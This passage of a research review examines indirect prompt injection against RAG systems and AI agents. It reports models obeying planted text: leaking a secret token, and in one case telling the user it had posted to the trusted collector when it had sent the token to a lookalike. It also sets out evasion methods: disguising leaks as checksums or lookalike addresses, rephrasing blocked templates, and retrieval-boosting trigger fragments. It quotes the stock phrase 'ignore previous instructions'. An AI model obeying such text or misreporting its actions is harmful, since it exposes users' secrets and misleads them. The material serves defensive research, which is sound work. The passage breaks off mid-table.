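This design leaves out much of what happens in a retrieval system. The model gets the whole page directly, so the attacker doesn't have to get past a retriever. The page also stays in one piece, whereas splitting it into passages could separate the request from the sentences that make it look normal. The experiment mainly measures the fourth condition in the EchoLeak chain, whether the model obeys. The agent has no second step in which it could check a strange request or have a refused action sent back to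 it.

### Overt attacks and technical requirements

Rahman and Kim first tested ten classes of attack, with 20 trials each. The classes included a direct instruction, an instruction hidden in the page's code, a claim that a newer policy had replaced the old one, encoded text, and an urgent request in the name of an IT audit. GPT-4o never leaked. GPT-4o-mini leaked in every trial of one class, which steered the agent's choice of tool, and in no others. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, leaked in 19.5% of all trials, nearly always in response to tool steering, the direct instruction or the supposed new policy.

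The researchers then expanded the tool-steering class into a family of eight pages. One, the baseline, simply routes the data to the attacker's address. Five make the token a required part of an otherwise normal request, so that leaving it out would look like an error. Two make the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, lists a broader technique of this kind, "task embedding", which makes the malicious action look like a natural step in the legitimate work.

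| How the page presents the leak | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain routing (baseline) | 0% | 0% |
| Login parameter | 0% | 85% |
| Address that resembles the trusted one | 40% | 100% |
| Mandatory field in a data format | 0% | 50% |
| Checksum | 100% | 100% |
| Subdomain that resembles the trusted one | 70% | 100% |
| Field for limiting traffic | 10% | 65% |
| Configuration value | 100% | 0% |
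| All eight pages | 40% | 62.5% |

The agent's messages suggest how this worked. When GPT-4o sent the token to the lookalike subdomain, it told the user that it was posting the content to the trusted collector. With the checksum page, it added the token to the end of its summary without comment. Pages of this kind contain no override phrases for a filter to match, although a judge told what to look for flagged all eight.

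The 40% average includes the baseline. Without it, GPT-4o leaked in 46% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 71%. Both averages also depend on which pages the researchers chose to write, so the results for individual pages are more informative. The configuration page always worked on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o-mini, while the login page never worked on GPT-4o and usually worked on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can't be sure a page will work just because it worked on another model.

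The experiment also varied more than whether a page contained a marker. Several of the overt attacks were plain requests for the token, with no system note or override phrase. The pages that succeeded contained neither a marker nor an open request for a secret, so markers alone can't explain the gap between the two groups.

Rahman and Kim repeated both sets of attacks on three more open-weight models. The table gives the success rates for all six.

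| Model | Ten overt classes | Eight-page family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

Mistral is the exception. It leaked most often in response to the overt attacks, and the technical framing added only 1.5 percentage points. Perhaps disguise helps mainly against a model that would otherwise refuse, which Mistral seldom did. That would explain Mistral's result, but the two columns are practically uncorrelated across the six models, and Rahman and Kim treat Mistral as an anomaly.

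All six models are old and far less capable than current ones, and four are small enough to run on a good personal computer. The figures show that wording can make this much difference, but not how much it makes today. OpenAI's ChatGPT product, as opposed to the bare GPT-4o model, leaked in none of 48 trials with pages of this type.

### Paraphrases and the effort curve

Each row of the first table covers a single wording of one page. To test how much the results depended on the exact wording, the researchers rewrote the checksum page and the configuration page five times each and ran every rewrite ten times on GPT-4o.

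The checksum rewrites had success rates from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. The five rewrites of the configuration page averaged only 14%, and the best reached 70%, so the other four never worked. The original page had succeeded in all 20 trials. This shows that a paraphrase can lose nearly all of an attack's effect even when it keeps the whole idea.

From the checksum rewrites, Rahman and Kim calculated an "attacker-effort curve", the chance that at least one of k different wordings works. For any set of k wordings with success rates p₁ to pₖ, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their failure rates. Averaging this over every possible set of k gives

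P(k) = 1 − average of (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

The published figures are consistent with five wordings that had success rates of 0, 0, 60, 100 and 100%. These rates make the curve easy to calculate.

- **One wording:** the chance of success is the mean, 52%.
- **Two wordings:** there are ten possible pairs, and only three of them avoid both of the wordings that always work. One of the three pairs is certain to fail and the other two fail 40% of the time. The average failure rate is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 10 = 18%, so the chance of success is 82%.
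- **Three wordings:** only one of the ten possible sets avoids both, and it fails 40% of the time. The average failure rate is 4%, so the chance of success is 96%.

Any four of the five must include one that always works, so the curve then reaches 100%.

The curve is steep partly because the attacker draws from only five rewrites. Someone who kept writing new paraphrases, each with an independent 52% chance, would succeed within three tries 89% of the time (1 − 0.48³). The curve also depends heavily on which page the attacker starts from. The same calculation for the configuration page gives 14%, 28% and 42%, and even trying all five rewrites gives only 70%.

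Still, the best result from several tries is a better guide to the danger than the average. The five wordings average 52%, but two always work, two never do and one falls in between. An attacker who finds one that always works can keep using it, including against other systems with the same model, while the operator has to withstand every wording, including those nobody has tested.

To pick the best wording, though, the attacker has to know which one worked. Finding out is easy in the kitchen shop example, where anyone can plant a text, ask the public chatbot about returns and look for "teal" in the answer. It is harder with an assistant that only a company's staff can use, unless the attacker can practise on a similar system. The attacker could also plant several versions at once, but each one gives a filter or a human reader another chance to detect the attack.

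### Thirteen new pages that all failed

The paraphrases all started from a page already known to work. Rahman and Kim also tried to write successful pages from scratch. Five presented the token as a credential in a credential field, five as an arbitrary identifier, and three as a key for caching or matching requests. GPT-4o leaked in none of the 130 trials.

The researchers expected pages to succeed when the token was the natural thing to put in the field. The result refuted that prediction, and they offer no other rule for predicting which pages will work. In a follow-up of 60 trials with 12 of the pages, the model never called the posting tool. Omitting the obvious wording is not enough. The text also has to make the model do something its task doesn't require, here sending data somewhere when the user had only asked for a summary.

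The 130 failures put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for these pages' success rate at 2.9%. But there were only 13 different pages, so the result is weaker evidence about new pages. Even if one new page in five worked, 13 in a row would fail about 5% of the time (0.8¹³), so an attacker who kept writing new pages might eventually have succeeded. The researchers didn't try new pages built around a lookalike address or use a program to search for wordings.

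In a test between paraphrasing and writing a new page, Rahman and Kim took a working checksum page and changed only the field's name and the clause that justified it. The original field leaked in all ten trials, and fields named as credentials leaked in none of 20. Four arbitrary identifiers leaked in 10 of 40 trials, and one of them leaked in six of its ten. Identifiers of the same kind had never leaked in the newly written pages, so much of the attack's success must depend on the text around the field.

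The researchers conclude that the template is the reusable part of the attack, and that one leaked working page is enough for others to use it. This would fit how people already plant text on the web, since they copied most of their injections from a few dozen templates. Copying also helps the defender, because a filter can block a template once somebody has recorded it. But the checksum rewrites suggest that a few minutes of rephrasing might get a blocked template past the filter.

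### What the confidentiality policy contributed

The disguised pages may have led GPT-4o to abandon a policy it was otherwise trying to follow. To test this, the researchers removed the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o still ignored all the overt attacks. With the eight-page family, it leaked in 38.1% of trials without the policy, compared with 31.9% with it.

That difference of six points is too small to mean much. The 31.9% comes from a repeat of the run that had earlier given 40%, so two runs with the same set-up differed by eight points. The policy seems to have done little or nothing, even though it expressly forbade what the model did. (A much broader policy, which ruled out passing on the token in any form, did stop the leaks.)

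Rahman and Kim think the model treats the planted text as part of its task. In their view, it fills in the checksum as a requirement for a proper summary, rather than weighing a request for a secret against a rule and deciding to break the rule. Overt attacks don't look like part of the task, so the model ignores them with or without a policy. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a text's source more by its style than by its label.

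However, the test removed only the written rule, not any caution GPT-4o had learned in training. The swapped field names suggest it had learned some, since calling the token a credential was enough to stop the leaks. Rahman and Kim infer that the page's vocabulary triggers the model's protective behaviour. If so, a single word can still make a disguised request fail, even though no list of override phrases would include that word.

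### Commands and statements

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed the same effect while designing 120 attacks on personal assistants that run on OpenClaw and similar software. Words such as "credential" and "secret" made the agent examine a request more closely, even in a skill file, which it treats as operating instructions. Replacing those words with bland operational terms took several attacks from complete failure to complete success.

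The researchers also compared commands with statements, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three attacks used fake compliance dashboards with the same styling and targeted the same kind of data. Two of them told the agent to update a record. In one case, the agent checked the claim against four other sources and left the database unchanged. In the other, it called the text a prompt injection but repeated the attacker's value in its warning, which the researchers counted as a partial success. The third dashboard gave no command and only stated that a system's fingerprint did not match. The agent reported this false finding to a vice-president as a problem blocking the work.

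Wei and colleagues conclude that commands set off the model's defences and that statements bypass them, whatever their content. Three cases can't support such a general rule. The alerts also differed in subject and in what they required of the agent. The commands were meant to make it change a record, while the statement only needed the agent to believe and repeat it. In the terms of the kitchen shop example, the third dashboard is a false document, so the experiment doesn't compare one request in two wordings.

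The researchers' early designs also count against the rule. Their first 12 web dashboards displayed false values, and all of them failed because the agents found different values in local files and trusted those. A false statement may work best when the agent's task includes reporting it. Wei and colleagues point out that someone investigating a system failure is supposed to report discrepancies.

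Attack success depended on the channel as well as the phrasing. Across all the cases on OpenClaw, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 55% of the time through skill files, 45% through emails and 20% through web pages. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that review proposed software changes. The most serious attacks came through configuration files that the agent loads as its operator's instructions, while leading models increasingly resist instructions in the description of a change. Passages in a RAG prompt are more like the web pages and change descriptions, unless the operator tells the model to treat its documents as authoritative.

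### When a marker helps the attacker

In some tests, the overt wording worked better. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, such as finding a report or checking a calendar. The model worked in a loop, calling a tool, reading the output and deciding what to do next. The first tool's output contained a planted request, for example to forward the data to an outside address. Rashidi wrote each request in four framings, keeping the action and target the same.

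| Framing | Successes out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona: announces that the model is now in a special mode | 15 | 75% |
| Authority: claims to be an urgent update or override | 12 | 60% |
| Helpful: gives a reason that seems to benefit the user | 11 | 55% |
| Neutral: adds the request as a plain sentence | 5 | 25% |

Rashidi compared each framing with the authority version and found no statistically significant differences. The neutral framing came closest to significance (p = 0.054). But the largest gap is between persona and neutral, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for that pair. Wording therefore very probably mattered, although 20 trials per framing are too few to rank the top three.

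Both overt framings beat the plain sentence, roughly the reverse of what Rahman and Kim found. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini also ignored nearly all of Rahman and Kim's overt attacks. Their agent held a secret with a policy attached, whereas Rashidi's handled ordinary office data and its job was to call tools. An obvious command may be enough when the action looks harmless but need disguising when it asks for a secret.

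These rates also allow a rough estimate of how much a keyword filter helps. Suppose the filter works like the scanner of Ahmed and colleagues and catches every authority and persona text. An attacker who switches to the plain sentence then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 75%, but adding a friendly reason raises that to 55%, so the filter removes little more than a quarter of the attacker's success. Rashidi likewise warns that a filter looking for words such as "important" or "override" will miss other framings.

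*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) isolated the marker more strictly. It tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. Across 510 cases with five calls each, a plain request made Jev choose the attacker's action in 2.0% of calls. Adding the marker, a phrase telling Jev to ignore previous instructions, reduced the rate to zero. A conversational version without the marker reached 1.3%, so removing the marker helped the attacker, but making the request sound more natural did not. These rates are too low to show much about practical danger, and Jev works differently from the chat models in RAG systems. In earlier research, the same phrase strengthened attacks on some of those chat models.

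In Ye and colleagues' file-leak experiment, openly claiming authority seems to have helped. They put one fixed command into 212 different wrappers. Wrappers that declared the text to be from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% for role confusion, which rose with the success rate. Such a declaration is as obvious as a bracketed system note, and a keyword filter could easily catch it.

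### Where the agent meets the text

Rahman and Kim tested a single decision, while Rashidi used a loop of tool calls, which also gives some idea of how the position of the wording affects its success. In a separate test, Rashidi kept the authority wording and moved it from the first tool's output to later ones. The success rate fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the fourth and fifth.

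The main reason is that the agent often finished before it reached the text. The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent encounters the payload, multiplied by the share of those in which it complies:

- first position: 18/20 × 12/18 = 60%
- second position: 7/20 × 4/7 = 20%
- third position: 7/20 × 2/7 = 10%

Compliance also seems to fall, perhaps because the agent is by then committed to its task. But there were only seven encounters at each of the later positions, too few to be sure. The zeros at the end are partly due to the experiment's design, since no task needed more than three tools. Letting the agent take three, five or seven turns made almost no difference.

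Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, never obeyed the payload at any position, but not every trial tested its resistance. When the payload was in the first tool's output, Haiku called no tool in nine of the 20 trials and so never saw the text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not do what the attacker wanted.

Rashidi's agent read its second tool's output in only seven of the 20 tasks, so even a perfectly worded instruction there could have succeeded in at most 35% of them. But Rahman and Kim's agent always received the planted page.

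## Trained detectors tested on harmless-sounding instructions

An operator whose keyword filter misses plain requests can switch to a trained detector. In June 2026, a researcher tested three released detectors on instructions placed in documents. The detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of harmless-sounding instructions, such as requests to answer in emoji, but only 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules.

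### A threshold set once and then frozen

A trained detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the text is an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

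One of the three detectors comes from the security company Protect AI. The other two are the larger (86M) and smaller (22M) versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the detector caught 99.74% of the attacks in a test with 20,000 prompts from datasets it wasn't trained on. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports that the larger version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

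The researcher chose the thresholds using direct prompts, meaning text that users type into a chatbot. Each threshold was just low enough to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, and the researcher kept it the same for all five test sets. Operators also have to pick a threshold before they know what attackers will send. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for Protect AI's detector, 0.004 for Prompt Guard 86M and 0.021 for the 22M version.

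| | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 86M | Prompt Guard 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Harmless-sounding instructions in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | |
| Documents without an injection | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Sentences containing trigger words | 46% | 19% | 13% |

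The attacks in documents came from BIPIA, a public benchmark that places instructions in emails, tables and similar material. The harmless-sounding ones asked for a translation, reversed text, emoji, or an answer in a code or cipher. As with the kitchen shop's "teal", these requests are a problem only because they come from someone who has no authority to make them.

Meta's Prompt Guard isn't really designed to catch harmless-sounding instructions. According to its model card, it labels a text malicious if it "explicitly attempts to override prior instructions". The previous version had a separate label for texts that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because the objective was "too broad to be useful". A document that asks for emoji without mentioning any earlier instructions is therefore outside the detector's stated scope. The 69% is a fair measure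 of how Prompt Guard performs as a general injection filter, but not of how well it does the narrower job Meta describes.

The jailbreak results also make the detectors look slightly better than they are. Protect AI says its model doesn't detect jailbreaks, yet the model missed only 14% of them. The company's list of training data includes the public dataset from which the researcher took the jailbreaks, so the model may have been trained on some of them. The two Prompt Guard versions caught nearly all the jailbreaks, but at the frozen thresholds they also flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in the same set.

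Another limit is that the test documents were short. Half of them had 19 tokens or fewer, about a sentence or two, and the longest had 206. The instruction always came at the end. Passages in a RAG store are often longer, and the experiment can't show whether the miss rates would be the same for them.

### Confident misses

If missed attacks scored just under the threshold, an operator could send borderline texts to a person or a slower check. The researcher therefore measured how far below it they were, using a metric called severity:

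S = average of (1 − p) over the attacks that the detector missed

A severity near 1 means that the detector scored the attacks it missed as almost certainly harmless. For example, three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 give a severity of 0.997. In the experiment, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every set with enough misses to measure.

The high severity is partly a result of how it is defined. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so severity is always above 1 − t. For Prompt Guard 86M, whose threshold was 0.004, it had to be above 0.996. The researcher acknowledges this and notes that the average score of the missed attacks was still two to thirty times lower than the threshold. This supports the practical conclusion, because a second check limited to borderline scores would have skipped most of them.

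A common measure of how far scores can be trusted gives no warning of the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, among the texts it scores at 0.2, about 20% are attacks. To compute the calibration error, a tester sorts the texts into groups by score, compares each group's average score with the share of attacks in it, and averages the differences, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (texts in group / all texts) × |average score − share of attacks|

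Suppose that 60 of 1,000 passages contain an injection and a useless detector gives every passage a score of 0.01. Because the scores are identical, all the passages fall into one group, with an average score of 0.01 and an attack share of 0.06. The pooled error is the difference, 0.05, which looks good although the detector has found nothing. For the 60 attacks alone, the correct value is 1, so the error is 0.99. The pooled error is much lower because the other 940 passages are harmless.

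On the documents with scams and misinformation, Prompt Guard 86M had a pooled calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The pooled error could be even lower in a real document store, where planted passages are much rarer. If 100 of a store's 100,000 passages were planted, a detector that scored every passage at zero would have a pooled calibration error of 0.001.

### What changes the score

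The high miss rates could come from the harmless wording or from the surrounding document. To separate these causes, the researcher tested two kinds of payload in two placements and recorded the average score for each combination.

| Detector | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
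| Prompt Guard 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector built for indirect injections should give higher scores in the document columns. None of the three did so to any useful extent. Prompt Guard 86M gave the harmless-sounding instruction a score near zero in either place, which fits Meta's description of its scope. Protect AI's detector often flagged the instruction on its own, but its average score fell by a factor of more than seven once a document surrounded it. (That average of 0.070 is still above the detector's threshold of 0.028, so a low average doesn't mean that every text passed.)

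Text in a document is also longer, and length alone might have lowered the score. To test this, the researcher surrounded the same instructions with equal amounts of either coherent document text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, Protect AI's detector gave an average score of 0.007 with the coherent text and 0.600 with the padding, so the coherence of the surrounding text, rather than its length, hid the instructions from this detector. The shop's returns policy is also coherent text, so it could hide an instruction in the same way.

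Another test kept the payload the same and made the wording more obvious. The researcher took about 210 attacks and added a sentence to each assuring whoever was checking the text that it was safe. Protect AI's miss rate fell from 68% to 19%, and Prompt Guard 86M's fell from 56% to 4%. The added sentence made the attacks no more dangerous, but it was a command of the sort that appears in known attacks, and both classifiers evidently respond to that style. At least for the filter, this is close to the comparison that was missing for EchoLeak, between the same attack with and without an overt sign.

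### False alarms on trigger words and ordinary records

A detector that responds to the style of known attacks should also flag harmless texts that share it. The experiment tests this with the trigger-word sentences from *InjecGuard* (2024). The paper picked out words that were much more frequent in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary prompts, then removed those that were merely common. A language model used the remaining words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. Protect AI's detector flagged 46% of these sentences at its frozen threshold.

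Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found the same weakness at the default threshold of 0.5. They collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, prompt design and similar subjects. Protect AI's detector flagged 22% of them and Prompt Guard 86M flagged 15%. A simple set of keyword rules flagged 23%, although it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in an ordinary test set. These prompts are a stress test, so an average chatbot would see far fewer false alarms, though a document store for security staff might not.

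A good score on a standard test did not prevent false alarms either. A detector that Shire and Kim trained rarely missed attacks or raised false alarms on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold would hardly have helped, because the detector scored most of the flagged prompts at 0.9 or higher. Training on additional harmless examples that resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written for the purpose, but most of the false alarms on prompts from the public collections remained.

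False alarms can also come from the format of a text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the outputs of tools that an AI agent calls, such as calendar entries and bank records. At the default threshold, Protect AI's detector flagged about 1% of ordinary business emails but 30% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. An operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would have lost 69% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Both Prompt Guard versions flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless outputs, which shows that the very low frozen thresholds in the June experiment caused much of their 15% and 3% false-alarm rates on its harmless documents.

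Liu advises measuring false alarms on the system's own texts before choosing a detector. This takes little effort because it requires no attacks. The kitchen shop, for example, would score every passage it has stored and have someone check the ones the detector flags.

### Whether the missed attacks work

The miss rate doesn't determine how much protection a filter gives, because not every attack succeeds. Suppose 41 of 100 attacks would work without a filter, and the filter catches 31 of the 100, a miss rate of 69%. If all 31 would have worked, only ten successful attacks get through, but if none of them would have worked, all 41 get through.

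The researcher therefore gave the document attacks to two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, without a filter. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. Requests for emoji worked every time, while reversed text and ciphers mostly failed. For Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 86M, 38 to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37 to 46% of the caught ones. Both detectors therefore caught successful attacks about as often as failed ones.

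These filters reduce successful attacks roughly in proportion to the share they catch. With Protect AI's detector in front of the 7B model, 26% of attacks would pass the filter and succeed, down from 41% without it. With Prompt Guard 22M, the figure would be 40%, almost the same as with no filter.

In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, detected emails worked more often than undetected ones, but the contestants were trying to avoid detection, whereas nobody adapted the fixed BIPIA instructions to a detector. In a further part of the June experiment, texts reworded to avoid a detector got past it much more often but succeeded less often against the model.

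### The form of the training examples

Ravia attributed EchoLeak's success to detectors being trained on too few realistic examples. Liu's results support the emphasis on realism. For each benchmark, Liu set thresholds so that every detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then compared the share of attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
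| Prompt Guard 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, often with a stock override phrase. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Liu added instructions to product names. BIPIA's instructions are the least conspicuous of the three. Prompt Guard 86M's detection rate is highest on AgentDojo and lowest on BIPIA, as one would expect from a detector of explicit overrides.

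PIGuard scored 95% on BIPIA in Liu's test, but this is weak evidence that a small classifier can find unmarked instructions, because its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA texts. Although the test attacks were not among those texts, they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. On AgentDojo, where both the attacks and the surrounding text looked different, PIGuard caught almost nothing.

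Training on the attack sentences didn't help PIGuard. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in the product names, but as short prompts. Inside the product records, PIGuard caught 52% of the texts whose instruction was in its training data and 56% of those whose instruction was not. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had none of the 62 instructions in its training data, as far as Liu could tell. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with instructions planted in them.

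This suggests that a company could get much better results by training a detector on its own kinds of documents, using versions of each with and without planted instructions. But even Horizon-Labs missed more than 60% of the BIPIA attacks. Requests for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest for nearly every detector to catch. Apart from PIGuard, the best detector caught 39% of these requests, and the others caught at most 20%.

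### What the operator asks a judge

The June experiment also tested Qwen2.5 7B as a judge, which can take the meaning of a text into account. The prompt asked whether each text contained a prompt injection, and the score was the probability the model gave to "yes". With a threshold frozen in the same way, the judge missed 80.5% of the harmless-sounding instructions in documents, a worse result than two of the three classifiers had. However, it flagged only 3% of the trigger-word sentences.

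The judge missed most of the attacks largely because its threshold had been chosen for direct prompts. In random pairs of one attack and one harmless document, it scored the attack higher 91% of the time. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so an operator could have lowered its threshold considerably, but not those of the classifiers. Protect AI's detector scored the attack higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the researcher reset the classifiers' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, their miss rates rose to between 96 and 100%.

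Rahman and Kim had far more success when they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, asking it whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged their disguised pages in all 80 checks and flagged none of the clean ones. But when GPT-4o-mini was the agent summarising the disguised pages, it leaked the secret in most trials, so a model can apparently recognise an instruction in one role and follow it in another.

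The 80 checks covered only eight different pages, and the question described exactly what was wrong with them. Rahman and Kim call the result an upper bound that a general detector may not reach. They also don't report how often the judge would flag legitimate technical documentation, where instructions to sign a request or include a token are common.

The two judges used different models, thresholds and questions and were tested on different attacks, so their results don't show how much the question mattered. Liu's experiment gives better evidence because it used one judge with one prompt throughout. That judge, also based on Qwen2.5 7B, received the user's request along with the text and decided whether the text was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The prompt emphasized actions and told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people. On BIPIA,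 the judge caught 69% of one group of attacks involving computer code and 61% of another, but only 1% of the instructions that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu didn't try other prompts, so the judge might have caught more of these instructions if asked a different question.

The kitchen shop's planted request belongs to that last group because it changes only the end of a correct answer about returns. The shop could ask a judge to check for that specific request, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. A broader question, such as whether a passage tells its reader how to answer customers, would also match the shop's own sentences, like a reminder for staff to mention that customers need a receipt.

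Judges are also vulnerable to injections. The added sentence made the classifiers catch more attacks, but it raised the miss rate of the June experiment's judge from 71% to 81%.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

All of these filters work on the text alone, whereas a probe uses the internal activations of the model that is doing the user's task, as in Ye and colleagues' work on role tags. A probe takes little extra compute because the model has to compute those activations anyway. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Typically, the probe checks everything and sends suspicious outputs to a slower second check, so a false alarm from the probe causes a delay but blocks nothing.

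Probes look nearly perfect in the usual test, which measures whether they can distinguish the moment just after an agent meets an injection from other moments in the conversation. But Kale and Vishwanath did almost as well with seven numbers that contained no information about the text's meaning, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and make the output longer, so a probe can pass without learning to recognise an injection.

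To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers varied one thing at a time. For each attack, they created four other versions of the same moment in the same task:

- a **clean twin**, with no injection
- a **look-alike**, with the attack's formatting around a harmless notice
- a **harmless instruction**, such as a reminder for staff to take their laptops to a workshop
- a **plain-text attack**, with the attacker's request but none of the formatting

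A good probe flags only the attack and its plain-text version. The researchers tested standard probes on six open-weight models. They then trained new probes on data that also included clean conversations, look-alikes and plain-text attacks. The table shows the median share of texts flagged at the default threshold, for applications seen in training and for new ones.

| Text | Standard, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Retrained, new applications |
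|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes caught plain-text attacks mostly because they flagged nearly everything at that point in a conversation. The retrained probes were much more selective and still caught almost all the plain-text attacks in familiar applications, which shows that a detector doesn't need obvious formatting to find an instruction. However, they missed 42% of the plain-text attacks in new applications.

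False alarms fell because of the new training data, since the same type of classifier trained on the standard data still flagged most twins and look-alikes in familiar applications. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, the standard probes would send about 315,000 of every million outputs in familiar applications to the second check, and the retrained probes would send about 74,000. At one second per check, this would reduce the checking time from 88 hours to 21.

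Better training data also helped a simple text classifier based on word counts. The classifier flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the standard data, and 4% when trained on the new data. With the new data, it caught 85% of plain-text attacks in those applications. In new applications, it caught none at the default threshold, while the retrained probes caught 58%. At least in this benchmark, the model's activations contained information about unmarked requests that carried over to new applications better than word counts did.

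The plain-text attacks are still easier to spot than the shop's planted sentence, because removing the formatting leaves a bare command, such as one to transfer money, in the middle of a bill. Kale and Vishwanath didn't rewrite the commands to match the style of the surrounding document, and they tested only AgentDojo's tasks.

The probes' misses did less harm than those of the text classifiers in the June experiment. In new applications, with a threshold set on each application's normal traffic, four of the six models had obeyed a far smaller share of the attacks that the retrained probe missed than of those it caught. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, had obeyed 1% of the missed attacks and 25% of the caught ones. A possible reason is that a probe takes its input from the same model that obeys or ignores the instruction, so an instruction that barely affects the model may also give the probe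 little to detect.

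## Whether a planted text is retrieved at all

In most of the tests described so far, researchers gave the planted text directly to the model or the detector. In a working RAG system, the text first has to score higher than legitimate passages. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens by planting one injected text at a time in 11 public document collections and searching them with ordinary questions. The text never reached the top five results. After they added a short string of words chosen to make it look relevant to the search software, it reached the top five 94% of the time on average.

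### Why a bare instruction rarely comes up

Chang and colleagues list three shortcuts in earlier tests. In some, the user asks about the latest email, which is the planted one. In others, the collection contains only the planted text, or the user's question includes special words that the attacker chose. These tests show what a model does with a planted text it has received, but not whether the system would have retrieved that text without the shortcut.

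The finding that injected text was never retrieved depends on the text used, which was an instruction to disregard everything else and answer "Yes". It had nothing to do with the subject of any question, so an embedding model will place it far from a question about, say, pensions. The kitchen shop's planted request, however, sits inside a returns policy that already matches questions about returns.

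In another experiment, they planted false documents about the subject of each question, with nothing added to help retrieval. These reached the top five for 46% of the questions in one collection, 56% in another and 100% in a third. Retrieval is therefore a serious obstacle for a bare command but a much smaller one for a text on the right subject.

### A part for the retriever and a part for the model

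Chang and colleagues divide a planted text into a "trigger fragment", which secures retrieval, and an "attack fragment", which carries the request. If the retriever returns five passages, the planted text gets through when

cos(q, d) > s₅,

where q is the question's vector, d is the vector of the whole planted text, and s₅ is the score of the fifth-best legitimate passage. The retrieval part raises the left side. It doesn't have to persuade the model of anything or even make sense to a person.

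The attacker in this study can't read the document store or inspect any model's internals, but can send text to the system's embedding model and get vectors back. Companies sell this access as an ordinary service. With commercial embedding models, preparing a text for one question cost between $0.21 and $0.76.

The same retrieval part also raised the similarity score when the researchers attached it to other requests. An attacker could therefore change the request and keep the retrieval part, which suggests that this part could also raise the score for an unmarked request. The study tested only openly marked requests, which resembled attacks from earlier research.

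### How often the text reached the top five

The table shows the results for five of the 11 collections. In the other six, the planted text reached the top five for 97.8 to 100% of the questions.

| Collection | Documents | Planted text in the top five |
|---|---|---|
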